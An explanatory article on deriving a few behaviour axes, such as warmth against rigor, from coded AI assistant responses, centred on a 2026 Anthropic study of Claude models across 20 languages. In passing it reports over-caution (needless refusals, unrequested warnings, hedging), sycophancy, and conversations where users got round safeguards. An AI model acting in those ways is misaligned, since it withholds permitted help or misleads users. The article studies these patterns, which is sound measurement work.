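# Summarising the behaviour and values of AI assistants with a few dimensions

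## What the dimensions are and the statistics they rest on

AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answer many requests that have no single right answer, and their replies differ in manner as much as in content. One reply may comfort the user, while another corrects the user's figures. To describe such habits across many conversations, researchers attach labels such as "warmth" or "accuracy" to each response, then use statistics to find which labels tend to appear together and which rarely do. The result is a small set of dimensions, or axes. Each axis is a number line with a group of labels at either end, and every response has a position on it. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reduced 339 labels on 309,815 conversations to four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigor.

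Psychologists have used these methods on descriptions of people since the 1930s, and had run into most of the difficulties long before AI assistants existed.

### From two answers to a table

Suppose a user pastes in the plan for a small bakery and asks what the assistant thinks. One answer takes four sentences to praise the idea, tell the user that the hardest part is already done, and suggest a next step. Another takes a page to compare the rent with expected sales, point out that the plan counts the same customers twice, and warn against signing a lease before a lender has agreed. Both answers are acceptable, but they leave the user in different moods and perhaps with different decisions. Anthropic uses business-plan feedback as an example because a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who send in the same plan could end up with different ideas of how good it is.

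To compare many answers, a labeller (a person or, in the largest studies, a language model) reads each one and checks it against a codebook, which is a fixed list of labels with definitions. The labeller marks each label 1 if the answer shows it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the labels are warmth, encouragement, rigor, accuracy, brevity and caution. The short answer shows warmth, encouragement and brevity, so its row is 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The long answer's row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. These rows leave out much of what the answers said. Nobody could tell from the second row that customers were double-counted, or judge whether the warning about the lease was sensible.

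Many such rows make a table of coded response data. The invented table below has six possible responses to the bakery request and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four of the labels. The last column is a simple axis score, the sum of the labels at the warm end minus the sum of the labels at the rigorous end.

| Response | Warmth | Encouragement | Rigor | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
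| 1. Praises the idea, suggests a next step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2. Recalculates the rent, finds the double count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3. Admires the owner's energy, urges them on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 4. Checks the market figures, asks for sources | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 5. Opens kindly, then tests the plan's logic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Rearranges the plan under standard headings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

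Responses 5 and 6 have the same score, although Response 5 is both warm and rigorous and Response 6 shows none of the four labels. A reader who sees only a score in the middle of an axis can't tell which kind of response it describes. Response 5 also shows that the two ends of an axis, or poles, do not exclude each other. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude, which can express warmth and rigor in one conversation even though more of one usually goes with less of the other.

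### Correlation, loading and variance explained

Warmth and encouragement are at the same end of the dimension because they tend to occur together in the table. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 (one label is present exactly when the other is absent) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the two always coincide). Both encouraging responses are also warm, but one warm response is not encouraging, so the correlation is 0.71. Rigor and accuracy also have a correlation of 0.71. Warmth and accuracy never occur in the same response, and their correlation is −0.71. Warmth and rigor occur together only in response 5, which gives a correlation of −0.33. If the labeller had not ticked rigor there, it would also have been −0.71. Six responses are therefore far too few to trust, and studies in this field use large samples partly so that one doubtful tick has little effect.

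A loading is a number for how strongly, and in which direction, a label belongs to an axis. In the bakery table, we can use each label's correlation with the score as its loading: 0.82 for warmth, 0.87 for encouragement, −0.82 for rigor and −0.87 for accuracy. Some studies use "loading" for a label's weight in the sum instead, so it helps to check which one a study reports. Researchers name each pole after the labels with the largest loadings on its side. Which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary. Personality psychologists, for example, call the same dimension "emotional stability" when it points one way and "neuroticism" when it points the other.

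Variance measures how widely the numbers in a column spread around their average, and the variance explained by an axis is the share of the total spread that the axis reproduces. The larger this share, the better someone could guess a response's four labels from its score alone. Here they could guess very well from a score of +2 or −2, but badly from a score of 0. The overall share is the average of the four squared loadings, about 71%, and most of the remaining 29% comes from responses 5 and 6.

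That figure makes the method look better than it usually would, because the four labels were chosen to correlate. Real codebooks contain hundreds of labels, many of them rare or unrelated to any broad pattern. Anthropic's four axes together capture 15% of the variation, and The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that this is the variation left after statistical controls for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A low share does not make an axis spurious, but it does mean that two responses with identical positions on the axes can still differ in most of what the labeller recorded.

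### Two methods with different aims

With hundreds of columns, nobody can pick the poles by eye, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) or factor analysis. PCA finds the weighted sum of labels with the greatest variance, which is the one that spreads the responses out most, and then finds further sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. When applied to the ones and zeros above, it recovers the weights of the hand-made score, which are equal in size, positive for warmth and encouragement, and negative for rigor and accuracy. PCA summarises the data without assuming anything about why labels go together. Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved variables account for the correlations and that each label also has some variation of its own. If a labeller applies "accuracy" erratically, PCA treats the erratic ticks as part of the spread to reproduce, while factor analysis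 treats them as specific to that label and uses the factors to account only for what accuracy shares with the other labels. Factor analysis therefore suits researchers who think something lies behind the labels, although a factor that fits the data well doesn't prove that such a thing exists.

Researchers currently use both PCA and factor analysis on language models. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to 385 trait scales in a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, using the model's internal activity rather than labelled replies. It found two main components, which it identifies as social warmth and intellectual competence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used factor analysis on questionnaire answers and kept five factors. It then scored each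 model on each factor by reversing items where needed so that they all pointed the same way, and averaging them.

### Where the idea comes from

The hope that a few dimensions can summarise a long list of descriptive words comes from personality psychology. It starts from the lexical hypothesis, which says that the differences between people that matter most in daily dealings become single words in the language, so a dictionary is a reasonable place to look for them. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched Webster's dictionary and found nearly 18,000 terms for describing people.

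An even closer precedent for the bakery table dates from two years earlier. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg's 1993 history, describes how L. L. Thurstone asked 1,300 raters each to think of a person they knew well and underline, in a list of 60 adjectives, every one they might use to describe that person. Each adjective was either underlined or not, just as a label is present or absent. Thurstone was surprised that only five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives.

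He never followed it up, and researchers argued for a long time about the right number of factors before arriving at the "Big Five". Raymond Cattell reduced about 4,500 trait terms to 35 variables and claimed to find at least a dozen factors, but other researchers who analysed his variables could replicate only five. John Digman thought there were ten or more until he re-examined the classic data sets and found that the studies matched strikingly well with five factors but disagreed with six or more. The five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, and a last one that some psychologists call intellect and others openness. Like the axes for AI assistants, they are mostly contrasts. Agreeableness, for example, has kindness, trust and warmth at one end and hostility, selfishness and distrust at the other.

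Two of Goldberg's remarks apply directly to AI assistants. The first is that the choice of variables has an enormous effect on where the factors lie, and no increase in sample size can make up for it. Thurstone found the right number of factors, but his adjectives were too odd a collection to yield today's Big Five. Similarly, a codebook with forty labels for kindness and two for honesty would pull the axes towards kindness however many conversations a company analysed. The second is that the defenders of five factors wanted a framework for arranging hundreds of traits, and never meant to reduce personality to five. The number of factors is also less settled than textbooks suggest. Saucier and Goldberg list rival structures with one, two or three very broad factors, and one with seven that appeared in Hebrew and Philippine studies.

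The lexical tradition is about traits. For values, the usual reference is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory also explains why some values should oppose each other. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten, among them achievement, benevolence, tradition and stimulation, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives. Values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one has consequences that hinder the other. For example, a person who pursues success is likely to neglect people who need help, and seeking novelty undermines old customs. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other contrasts openness to change with conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. The order of the values matters more than their number.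 A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), which tested it on 6,059 people in ten countries, found largely the predicted order.

The statistics behind a warmth–rigor axis don't show that it, too, reflects a conflict of motives. A negative correlation in a table of responses means only that two labels seldom appear together. The reason might be a real trade-off, a habit from training, the kind of request that tends to call for each, or a labeller who stops looking for rigor once the tone is friendly. Schwartz's dimensions also don't fit assistants especially well. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic study whose list of 3,307 values the later work condensed, matched every one of Schwartz's values to something in Claude's conversations. But the values that stayed most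 constant across contexts concerned service and competence, such as helpfulness and thoroughness, and few of the human frameworks the study examined had any place for a value like logical coherence.

### Expressed values, held values and self-description

Schwartz defines values as beliefs that are bound up with emotion and guide a person across situations. A tick in the "encouragement" column does not imply that a model holds such a belief. Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response, and they judge it from the response alone. If a user complains that a job does not match the role they signed up for, and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the expressed value might be labelled "personal agency". Huang and colleagues say that conversations can never fully settle whether the model holds the value inwardly. The Decoder notes that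 Anthropic's 2026 study also describes patterns in responses and does not attribute values to Claude as an agent. Expressed values are also distinct from intended ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match them.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs a public dashboard which it says measures each model's "OWN preferences and values". It asks models to choose between two options at a time, over thousands of pairs, and builds a ranking from the choices. What philosophers call a superficialist view supports talking this way, since it holds that to believe something just is to show a stable enough pattern of outward behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested a modest version of this idea. Language models chose between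 pairs of drugs, policies or software tools that differed on four graded attributes, and Freedman and Toni fitted a simple statistical model to the choices and used it to predict new ones. Its predictions were right 80% of the time, so the choices were far from random. But when the language models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the fitted model only 61% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the fitted model, which is itself a reconstruction. Still, Freedman and Toni's middle position seems about right: the choices are orderly enough to speak of priorities, but the models' own account of those priorities is unreliable.

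Self-report, a model's answers to questions about its own behaviour, should therefore be treated separately from labels on what the model did. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies a similar distinction from economics to language models. Stated preferences are the principles a model articulates when asked in general terms, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete situations. The gap between them depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when models may answer "neutral" to the abstract questions, their stated values correlate much more strongly with their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When models may also answer "neutral" in the scenarios, many do so so consistently that the correlation drops to around zero or below.

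Contreras offers the most direct comparison of questionnaire answers with rated behaviour. He gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about typical assistant behaviour, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to each model 30 times. The answers were very consistent. He then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had human raters and language-model judges assess them on the same five factors. The humans rated a subset of 300. Humans and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness had the highest correlation, at 0.40, yet models that called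 themselves wordy hardly wrote more words. With 25 models, the correlation for each factor is imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out more than a weak link. An axis built from questionnaire answers can therefore rank models differently from an axis of the same name built from labelled responses.

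## A full example: four axes from 309,815 conversations with Claude

For its study of 13 July 2026, Anthropic analysed replies that Claude had already written to users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, rather than asking its models about themselves. The researchers wanted to know how Claude models differ in the values they express, and whether people who write to Claude in different languages get the same treatment. Each model goes through slightly different character training, the part of training that shapes an assistant's manner and values, and the company would like to trace differences in behaviour to the decisions that caused them. Claude's constitution names warmth, caution and honesty among its core values but doesn't specify how they should vary between languages, so the researchers had no target to judge their findings against.

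### Building the table

Huang and colleagues had collected the original 3,307 value labels from earlier conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The 2026 team grouped labels with similar meanings by hand into a codebook of 339.

The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026. The team kept only those in which the user gave Claude a subjective task. According to The Decoder, this meant that Claude had to weigh trade-offs or make its own judgement. Advising a user on whether to take a new job would qualify. The results therefore provide little evidence of how Claude behaves when it converts a file or solves an equation.

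The team drew equally from three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, which gave it roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of a model with a language. (Sonnet is Anthropic's faster and cheaper line, Opus the more capable one.) The equal shares keep English from dominating the sample. English makes up a twentieth of it, whatever its share of real traffic, so when Anthropic reports that Claude leans towards caution in English, it is comparing English with the average of 20 equally weighted languages rather than with the typical conversation on the site.

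Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, which makes a table of about 105 million ones and zeros. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, which the team needed as controls. Suppose Hindi speakers ask for comfort more often than Russian speakers do. Claude would then look warmer in Hindi even if it answered such requests identically in both languages. The team adjusted statistically for task, topic and the user's values to try to isolate the part of the difference that comes from Claude.

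Sonnet 4.6 was both the labeller and one of the three models under study, which The Decoder counts among the study's weaknesses. It reports that the team had people review a portion of the labels by hand and ran a test on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. A labeller that treats all languages alike should give a conversation the same labels after translation. Anthropic still does not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

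The last step was to reduce the 339 columns to four axes, which capture 15% of the variation. In its article, Anthropic calls this step only "dimensionality reduction", a general term that covers both PCA and factor analysis, and leaves the details to an appendix.

### The four axes

The labels that contribute most to each pole are these:

| Axis | Strongest labels at the first pole | Strongest labels at the second pole |
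|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
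| Candor vs. Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

The bakery plan can illustrate all four axes. On the first, a deferential reply helps the owner word an offer for the lease, as asked, while a cautious one first warns against signing. The second, warmth against rigor, is the contrast already described between praising the idea and recalculating the rent. On the third, one reply explains the reasoning behind every change to the plan, while another returns only the corrected plan. On the last, a candid reply admits that it can only guess how much bread the neighbourhood buys, while a reply at the execution end supplies a polished sales forecast without that admission.

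Some labels appear twice in the table. "Accommodation" and "respect for preferences" count towards both deference and brevity, and "transparency" counts towards both rigor and candor. This is reasonable because a label's contribution depends on what it contrasts with. Doing just what the user asked looks like deference when the alternative is a warning, and like brevity when the alternative is a long explanation. The names of the poles are therefore shorthand. For instance, "efficiency" is one of the strongest labels for rigor, which few readers would guess from the name alone.

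Most of the 339 values in the codebook have little influence on any given axis. Anthropic reports that roughly 250 to 280 of them contribute less than the average value, so each axis depends mainly on a few dozen. The two ends of an axis are also more opposed in some cases than in others. The Decoder reports that Claude tended to be less cautious where it was more deferential, and less rigorous where it was warmer. On the other two axes, a single conversation could show both poles, so Claude could be deep and brief, or candid and focused on execution.

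### Three models

The researchers placed each model on an axis by averaging the positions of all its conversations, about 103,000 per model. They measured how far each model's average was from the overall average in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the distance between a typical conversation and the overall average, so a model at 0.2 is about a fifth of that distance away. All the models were about that close to the overall average or closer. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations, though "structured and detectable".

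Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations and towards deference and brevity by 0.14 each. It affirms users' ideas and work more often than the other two models, copies users' tone and formality, jokes, comforts people without judging them, and adds creative touches to its writing.

Opus 4.7 has the strongest leanings, at 0.24 towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. It points out risks that nobody asked about, disputes false assumptions, criticises users' work frankly and explains how it reached its conclusions. It also acknowledges its own errors and limitations, which puts it on the candor side of the fourth axis. Opus 4.6 is closer to the middle, at 0.10 towards rigor, 0.09 towards deference and 0.08 towards brevity, and it leans towards execution. It gets to the point and stays within the scope of the request.

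These descriptions of behaviour come from short notes on how Claude had expressed each value, which the labeller wrote whenever it marked a value as present. The team took the values on which the models differed most, grouped notes that described similar behaviour, and summarised each group. The summaries add detail that the numbers lack, since a position of 0.17 towards warmth doesn't show whether the model tells more jokes or gives more compliments.

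Anthropic's article says Opus 4.7 leans most strongly towards rigor, which fits badly with its own numbers. Each model supplied a third of the sample and the positions are distances from the sample's average, so the three positions on any axis should roughly cancel out. They do on the first axis (0.14 and 0.09 towards deference, 0.24 towards caution) and on the third. On the second, Sonnet 4.6 is 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is 0.10 towards rigor, which leaves Opus 4.7 only about 0.07 towards rigor. By that arithmetic, Opus 4.6 is slightly more rigorous than Opus 4.7. The gap is only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, but it matters because Anthropic says people know Opus 4.7 for its rigor.

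### Do the profiles match the models people know?

That reputation is part of Anthropic's evidence that the axes measure something real. Claude.ai users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Anthropic's staff describe Opus 4.7 as comparatively transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as brief. The launch post for Sonnet 4.6 called it warm, honest and prosocial. The researchers argue that because the axes match these impressions, the method is probably "tracking something real about how the models actually behave".

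The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's descriptions of its models is not an independent check. The objection seems right about the staff impressions and the launch post. The same company trained the models, described them, chose the labels, supplied the labeller and named the axes, and an idea of what "warm" means for Claude could have entered at any of these stages. Impressions are also easy to match when nobody has written them down as predictions beforehand. Of the three words in the launch post, only "warm" has a clear counterpart in Sonnet 4.6's profile. "Honest" belongs to the candor pole, where the article singles out Opus 4.7.

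The users' comments are better evidence, because people who complained about hedging were not thinking about axes. A very different test from the same company also agrees with the profile of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the testing document released with that model on 24 July, describes a simulated job in which Claude must find out why a computing task keeps failing. The evidence is confusing, and a careless investigator would take a healthy machine out of service, when the right course is always to leave it alone. Opus 4.7 scored higher on this test than the newer Mythos 5, and the card attributes this to a general hesitancy to act, explicitly not to more thorough work. That seems to fit the model with the strongest lean towards caution, but it is weak support, because Mythos 5 was not in the study of values and reluctance to switch off a server may have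 little to do with a habit of warning people about leases.

### Twenty languages

The researchers calculated profiles for the 20 languages the same way as for the three models. Languages differed most on the warmth–rigor axis, then on candor–execution, and least on the other two.

Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and the most rigor in English and Russian. In Hindi and Arabic, according to the notes on behaviour, it used polite language, was more playful, and affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian it challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude leaned most towards candor in Dutch, largely because it admitted its mistakes, and most towards execution in Indonesian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

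In English, Claude leans towards caution, rigor, depth and candor. In Arabic, it leans towards the opposite end of each axis, which means deference, warmth, brevity and execution. Opus 4.7 has the same four leans as English. This could be a coincidence, or all four axes could reflect a single broader contrast between replies that scrutinise a request and replies that oblige. Two languages and one model are too few to tell.

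Hindi, like many languages, marks respect in its pronouns and verb forms, so a reply can be polite in ways that English grammar does not offer. If the labeller counts this politeness as warmth, part of the difference between Hindi and English comes from the languages rather than from how Claude treats the people who use them. The test with translated conversations doesn't remove this problem, because a good translation into Hindi would add the polite forms too.

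Anthropic had expected some variation because its earlier tests had found differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests. It offers several possible explanations for the new differences and does not choose between them. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of training data. If professional documents make up an unusually large part of the data in some language, Claude may pick up the values of professional writing in that language. Claude may also be following each language's different conversational norms.

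If the quantity of training data were the main cause, Claude should depart furthest from its intended character in the languages with the least data, whatever their speakers' norms. If norms were the main cause, languages with similar norms should have similar profiles, even when one has far more data than the other. Comparing the 20 profiles with the amount of training text in each language would be a start, but outsiders would need figures from the company to do this.

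The cause also affects whether anyone should try to remove the differences. A Hindi-speaking bakery owner might find a blunt audit of the plan rude and stop reading, so a warmer reply could be more useful, but it would be worse if it left the owner believing that a weak plan is strong. Anthropic says the values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose" and acknowledges that it doesn't know which kinds of variation users want. It proposes to learn the views of people who speak the languages before deciding how Claude's values should vary. It has found that Claude encourages people more in some languages, but it hasn't measured whether this affects users, for example by changing their decisions.

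### What Anthropic wants to do with the axes

In its research proposals, Anthropic would like to trace differences to particular data or stages of training. It could also use its interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, to ask users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, and then relate the answers to the values Claude expressed. Language and model are unlikely to be the only influences, so the researchers also want to know whether Claude's values shift with a user's age, profession or region, even when Claude could infer these only from the topic and the user's style.

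Under other proposals, the company would use the axes routinely. It could profile a model before and after release to detect unexpected shifts. It could check whether certain profiles go together with bad behaviour, such as departures from the constitution. It could also try to steer Claude along an axis by changing the character training or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), then measure whether the model had moved as intended.

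There is already some evidence that a system prompt can do this. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political positions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time without added instructions. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly, the figure was 60.2%. The study of values used only conversations from Claude.ai, so its profiles describe each model together with the instructions it receives there. A developer who builds a product on Opus 4.7 with different instructions might get a model with a different profile.

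Anthropic has released many models since July, but it does not yet seem to report the axes routinely in its system cards. The Opus 5 card appeared eleven days after the study and has no section on value profiles, and neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed on 1 September. Both cards have a section called "Character traits" instead.

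For Opus 5, the character scores come from an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions. In each session, an investigator model puts the model under test through a simulated scenario, and a judge model, Mythos 5, scores the transcript on several dozen qualities. A few of the character traits resemble poles of the axes, such as "warmth", defined as keeping a positive attitude towards the user even when disagreeing, and "intellectual depth", a habit of nuanced reasoning. But Anthropic chose these traits in advance and regards one direction as better for almost all of them, whereas the axes came from the data and neither end is better. Anthropic has not said, for example, that Claude should be as warm as possible even if that makes it less rigorous.

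The audit also scores each trait separately, so a model can score higher on two of them at once. Opus 5 was warmer than Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, though not as warm as Opus 4.8, and slightly more condescending than all three. A single score on an axis from warmth to rigor would not show that combination.

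## Choosing what to label and who labels it

An axis can only combine labels from the researchers' codebook, as their labeller applied them to the responses they sampled. Researchers settle all of this before they run any statistics. Huang and colleagues are a useful example because they published the prompts behind the list that Anthropic later condensed.

### Which responses to sample

Researchers can take responses from real use, or write their own prompts and collect the answers. Real conversations show what users receive, but different models get different requests, and outsiders usually can't see the data. With written prompts, every model answers the same questions and anyone can repeat the test, though the questions may not resemble what people ask. Huang and colleagues used a random sample of 700,000 real conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant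 in 91% of them.

They then had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, filter out the mostly factual exchanges. The filter dropped questions with a checkable answer, such as the capital of France, and tasks that rely on established knowledge, such as debugging a function. It kept requests that depend on the user's circumstances, such as planning two weeks in Italy, and questions of pure preference, such as whether to change careers. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44%. Reviewers checked 90 of the filter's decisions and found that two were wrong.

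Filtering removes replies that show hardly any values, such as one that names the capital of France. Hundreds of thousands of these would otherwise fill the table with zeros. But factual answers also show habits, such as whether an assistant admits that it is unsure of a date or adds a warning to an answer about medicines. Researchers interested in candor or caution lose this evidence when they filter.

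A filter can also keep a larger share of one model's conversations than of another's. This one kept 43% of conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% of those with Claude 3 Opus, probably because people used Opus more for academic papers and fiction. Some of the difference between two models' values may therefore come from what their users wanted.

Rare values hardly appear in a random sample. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 people to rate posts from the social network X for the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. They first used GPT-4o to screen the posts so that they could include more with rarer values. This gave them enough examples to study, but the sample no longer shows how often each value occurs on X.

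### Discovering labels or taking them from a theory

A list taken from a theory, like the one Epstein and colleagues used, comes with tested definitions and makes results comparable across studies. But a labeller can't record anything that isn't on the list. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, give the example of the World Values Survey, which includes a question about trust in the World Health Organization but can't cover every institution and technology.

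Huang and colleagues drew their labels from the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values the assistant had shown, in one to four words each, or wrote "none". In one published example, a user wants proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant declines to rule on the matter, describes both positions and refers the user to a scholar. The labels for this conversation are "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". Conversations had four labels on average, and there were 3,307 different labels across the sample, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

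Discovered lists also have gaps. The system removed any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, to protect privacy. The labels also date from Claude 3 and 3.5, so the 2026 codebook may have no column for any habit that newer models have picked up since.

However researchers get their labels, they have to write down what counts as showing a trait or value. Suppose a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one. Reviewers for Huang and colleagues found it hard to say whether "religious devotion" was Claude's value or only the text's. Similarly, if the bakery owner asks for a cheerful leaflet, one labeller might tick warmth because of the leaflet, while another might look for kindness towards the owner. Researchers must also decide whether behaviour is enough or the assistant has to state the value outright. If it has to be stated, the currency conversation keeps only the labels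 "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise".

Such details affect model labellers as much as people. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) calls the codebook the main way to control the quality of a model's labels. It cites work by Halterman and Keith on concepts such as protest and political violence, where giving the model full definitions instead of only the label names materially changed how valid its labels were.

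The codebook should also let the labeller say that there is nothing to report. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Claude also tends to use strong words, so it may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading results.

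### How finely to split the labels

Huang and colleagues arranged their 3,307 labels into 266 groups, then into 26, and finally into five. A program turned each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and put labels with similar numbers together. A language model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. The top five groups divide up everything the labeller recorded:

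| Group | Share of all recorded values | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | quality, efficiency, getting things to work |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | rigor, logic, sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, ethics, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, autonomy, self-expression |

The program sorted the labels into these groups by meaning, whether or not the labels occur in the same conversations, so the groups are not dimensions. There are five because the researchers set the program to produce five.

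Anthropic based the axes on a codebook of 339 labels, each of which replaces about ten of the original ones. Merging labels makes the table manageable, but it limits which behaviours an axis can separate. Each label has one column in the table, and an axis is a weighted sum of columns, so behaviours merged into one label always get the same weight. For example, the original list has separate labels for patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy. If a codebook merges them into "autonomy", no axis can put patient autonomy at one pole and team autonomy at the other, even if Claude never shows both together.

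Merging two labels can even hide a pattern. Suppose that half of 100 responses are warm, ten of the cool ones criticise the user's work frankly, and ten of the warm ones admit a mistake. Warmth then has a correlation of −0.33 with frank criticism and +0.33 with admitting mistakes. If the codebook counts both as "honesty", that label appears in ten warm and ten cool responses, so its correlation with warmth is zero.

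Splitting labels too finely causes a different problem. The four strongest labels at Anthropic's warm pole include both "positivity" and "positive framing", and those at the cautious pole include "responsibility", "responsible communication" and "responsible guidance". A single sentence in a reply could easily earn both positivity labels or all three responsibility labels. Some of the correlation among the labels at each pole may therefore come from the wording of the codebook rather than from Claude's habits. Researchers can test this by merging the near-synonyms and repeating the analysis to see whether the same axis appears.

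### Common and rare labels

Merging also makes labels more common, which matters because most values are rare. Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values occurred in less than 0.04%. At those rates, 10,000 responses would include about 2,340 with helpfulness and fewer than four with a typical rare value.

A label that applies to only four responses will have almost no effect on PCA unless researchers rescale the columns first. PCA finds the weighted sum of columns with the greatest variance, and a column of ones and zeros has variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. The variance is 0.179 for helpfulness and 0.0004 for the rare label, about 450 times less. The rare label also can't correlate strongly with a common one. Even if all four of its responses are also helpful, the correlation is only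 0.04, because 2,336 other helpful responses lack the rare label. Professionalism is nearly as common as helpfulness, so their correlation could reach 0.99.

Labelling errors also do far more damage to a rare label than to a common one. Suppose the labeller never misses a label but wrongly ticks it in 1% of the responses that lack it. Helpfulness then gets 2,340 true ticks and 77 false ones. The rare label gets four true ticks and 100 false ones, so 96% of its ticks are wrong, even though the labeller judged 99% of the responses correctly. Merging ten such rare labels into one gives at most 40 true ticks, which is fewer than the false ones.

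Some rare labels are important enough to keep. The rare values in the 2025 study included "dominance" and "amorality", which Huang and colleagues think came mostly from conversations in which users had got round Claude's safeguards. A safety team would want to know about those conversations even if they don't affect any axis.

### Presence, strength or a choice between two values

The simplest method is to record whether each label is present. This is quick, which helps when there are 339 labels, but one kind phrase counts as much as a page of comfort. A zero is also ambiguous, because a reply that only rearranges a user's bakery plan and one that mocks the plan both get a zero for warmth. Friedman and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by recording whether a text supports a value, contradicts it or does neither.

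Rating scales capture strength but are somewhat less reliable. Epstein and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 6. Huang and colleagues graded how far Claude supported or resisted the values the user expressed. Reviewers accepted 90% of these grades, a lower share than for the plain lists of Claude's values. Mild support was hard to tell from strong support because an assistant is friendly and enthusiastic by default.

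A labeller can also decide which of two values a response puts first. This produces a clear answer where a scale might give both values a 4, but it makes the two values opposites in the data whatever the assistant does. Response 5 in the bakery table, which opens kindly and then tests the plan's logic, would have to count as either warm or rigorous. Presence labels allow it to count as both, so they are better for researchers who want to find out whether two values exclude each other.

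### What 98.8% agreement means

Huang and colleagues report that Claude's lists of values matched human judgement 98.8% of the time, which corresponds to 79 of 80 conversations. Six reviewers split the conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. For each one, the reviewer thought of values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little from the text.

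The test is good at catching values that the labeller made up but much weaker at catching values that the labeller missed, even though the reviewers were told to consider coverage. A person who has just read a plausible list can easily accept it as complete, and the study doesn't report how many values were missed.

The results suggest that the labeller left out a lot. It named "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations, yet Claude was surely trying to help in more than a quarter of them. A model that is free to name any values will name the few that stand out, so a missing label may only mean that something else was more noticeable. The 2026 labeller had to decide on all 339 labels each time, so its zeros are more informative. Because of this difference, the frequencies in the two studies aren't comparable.

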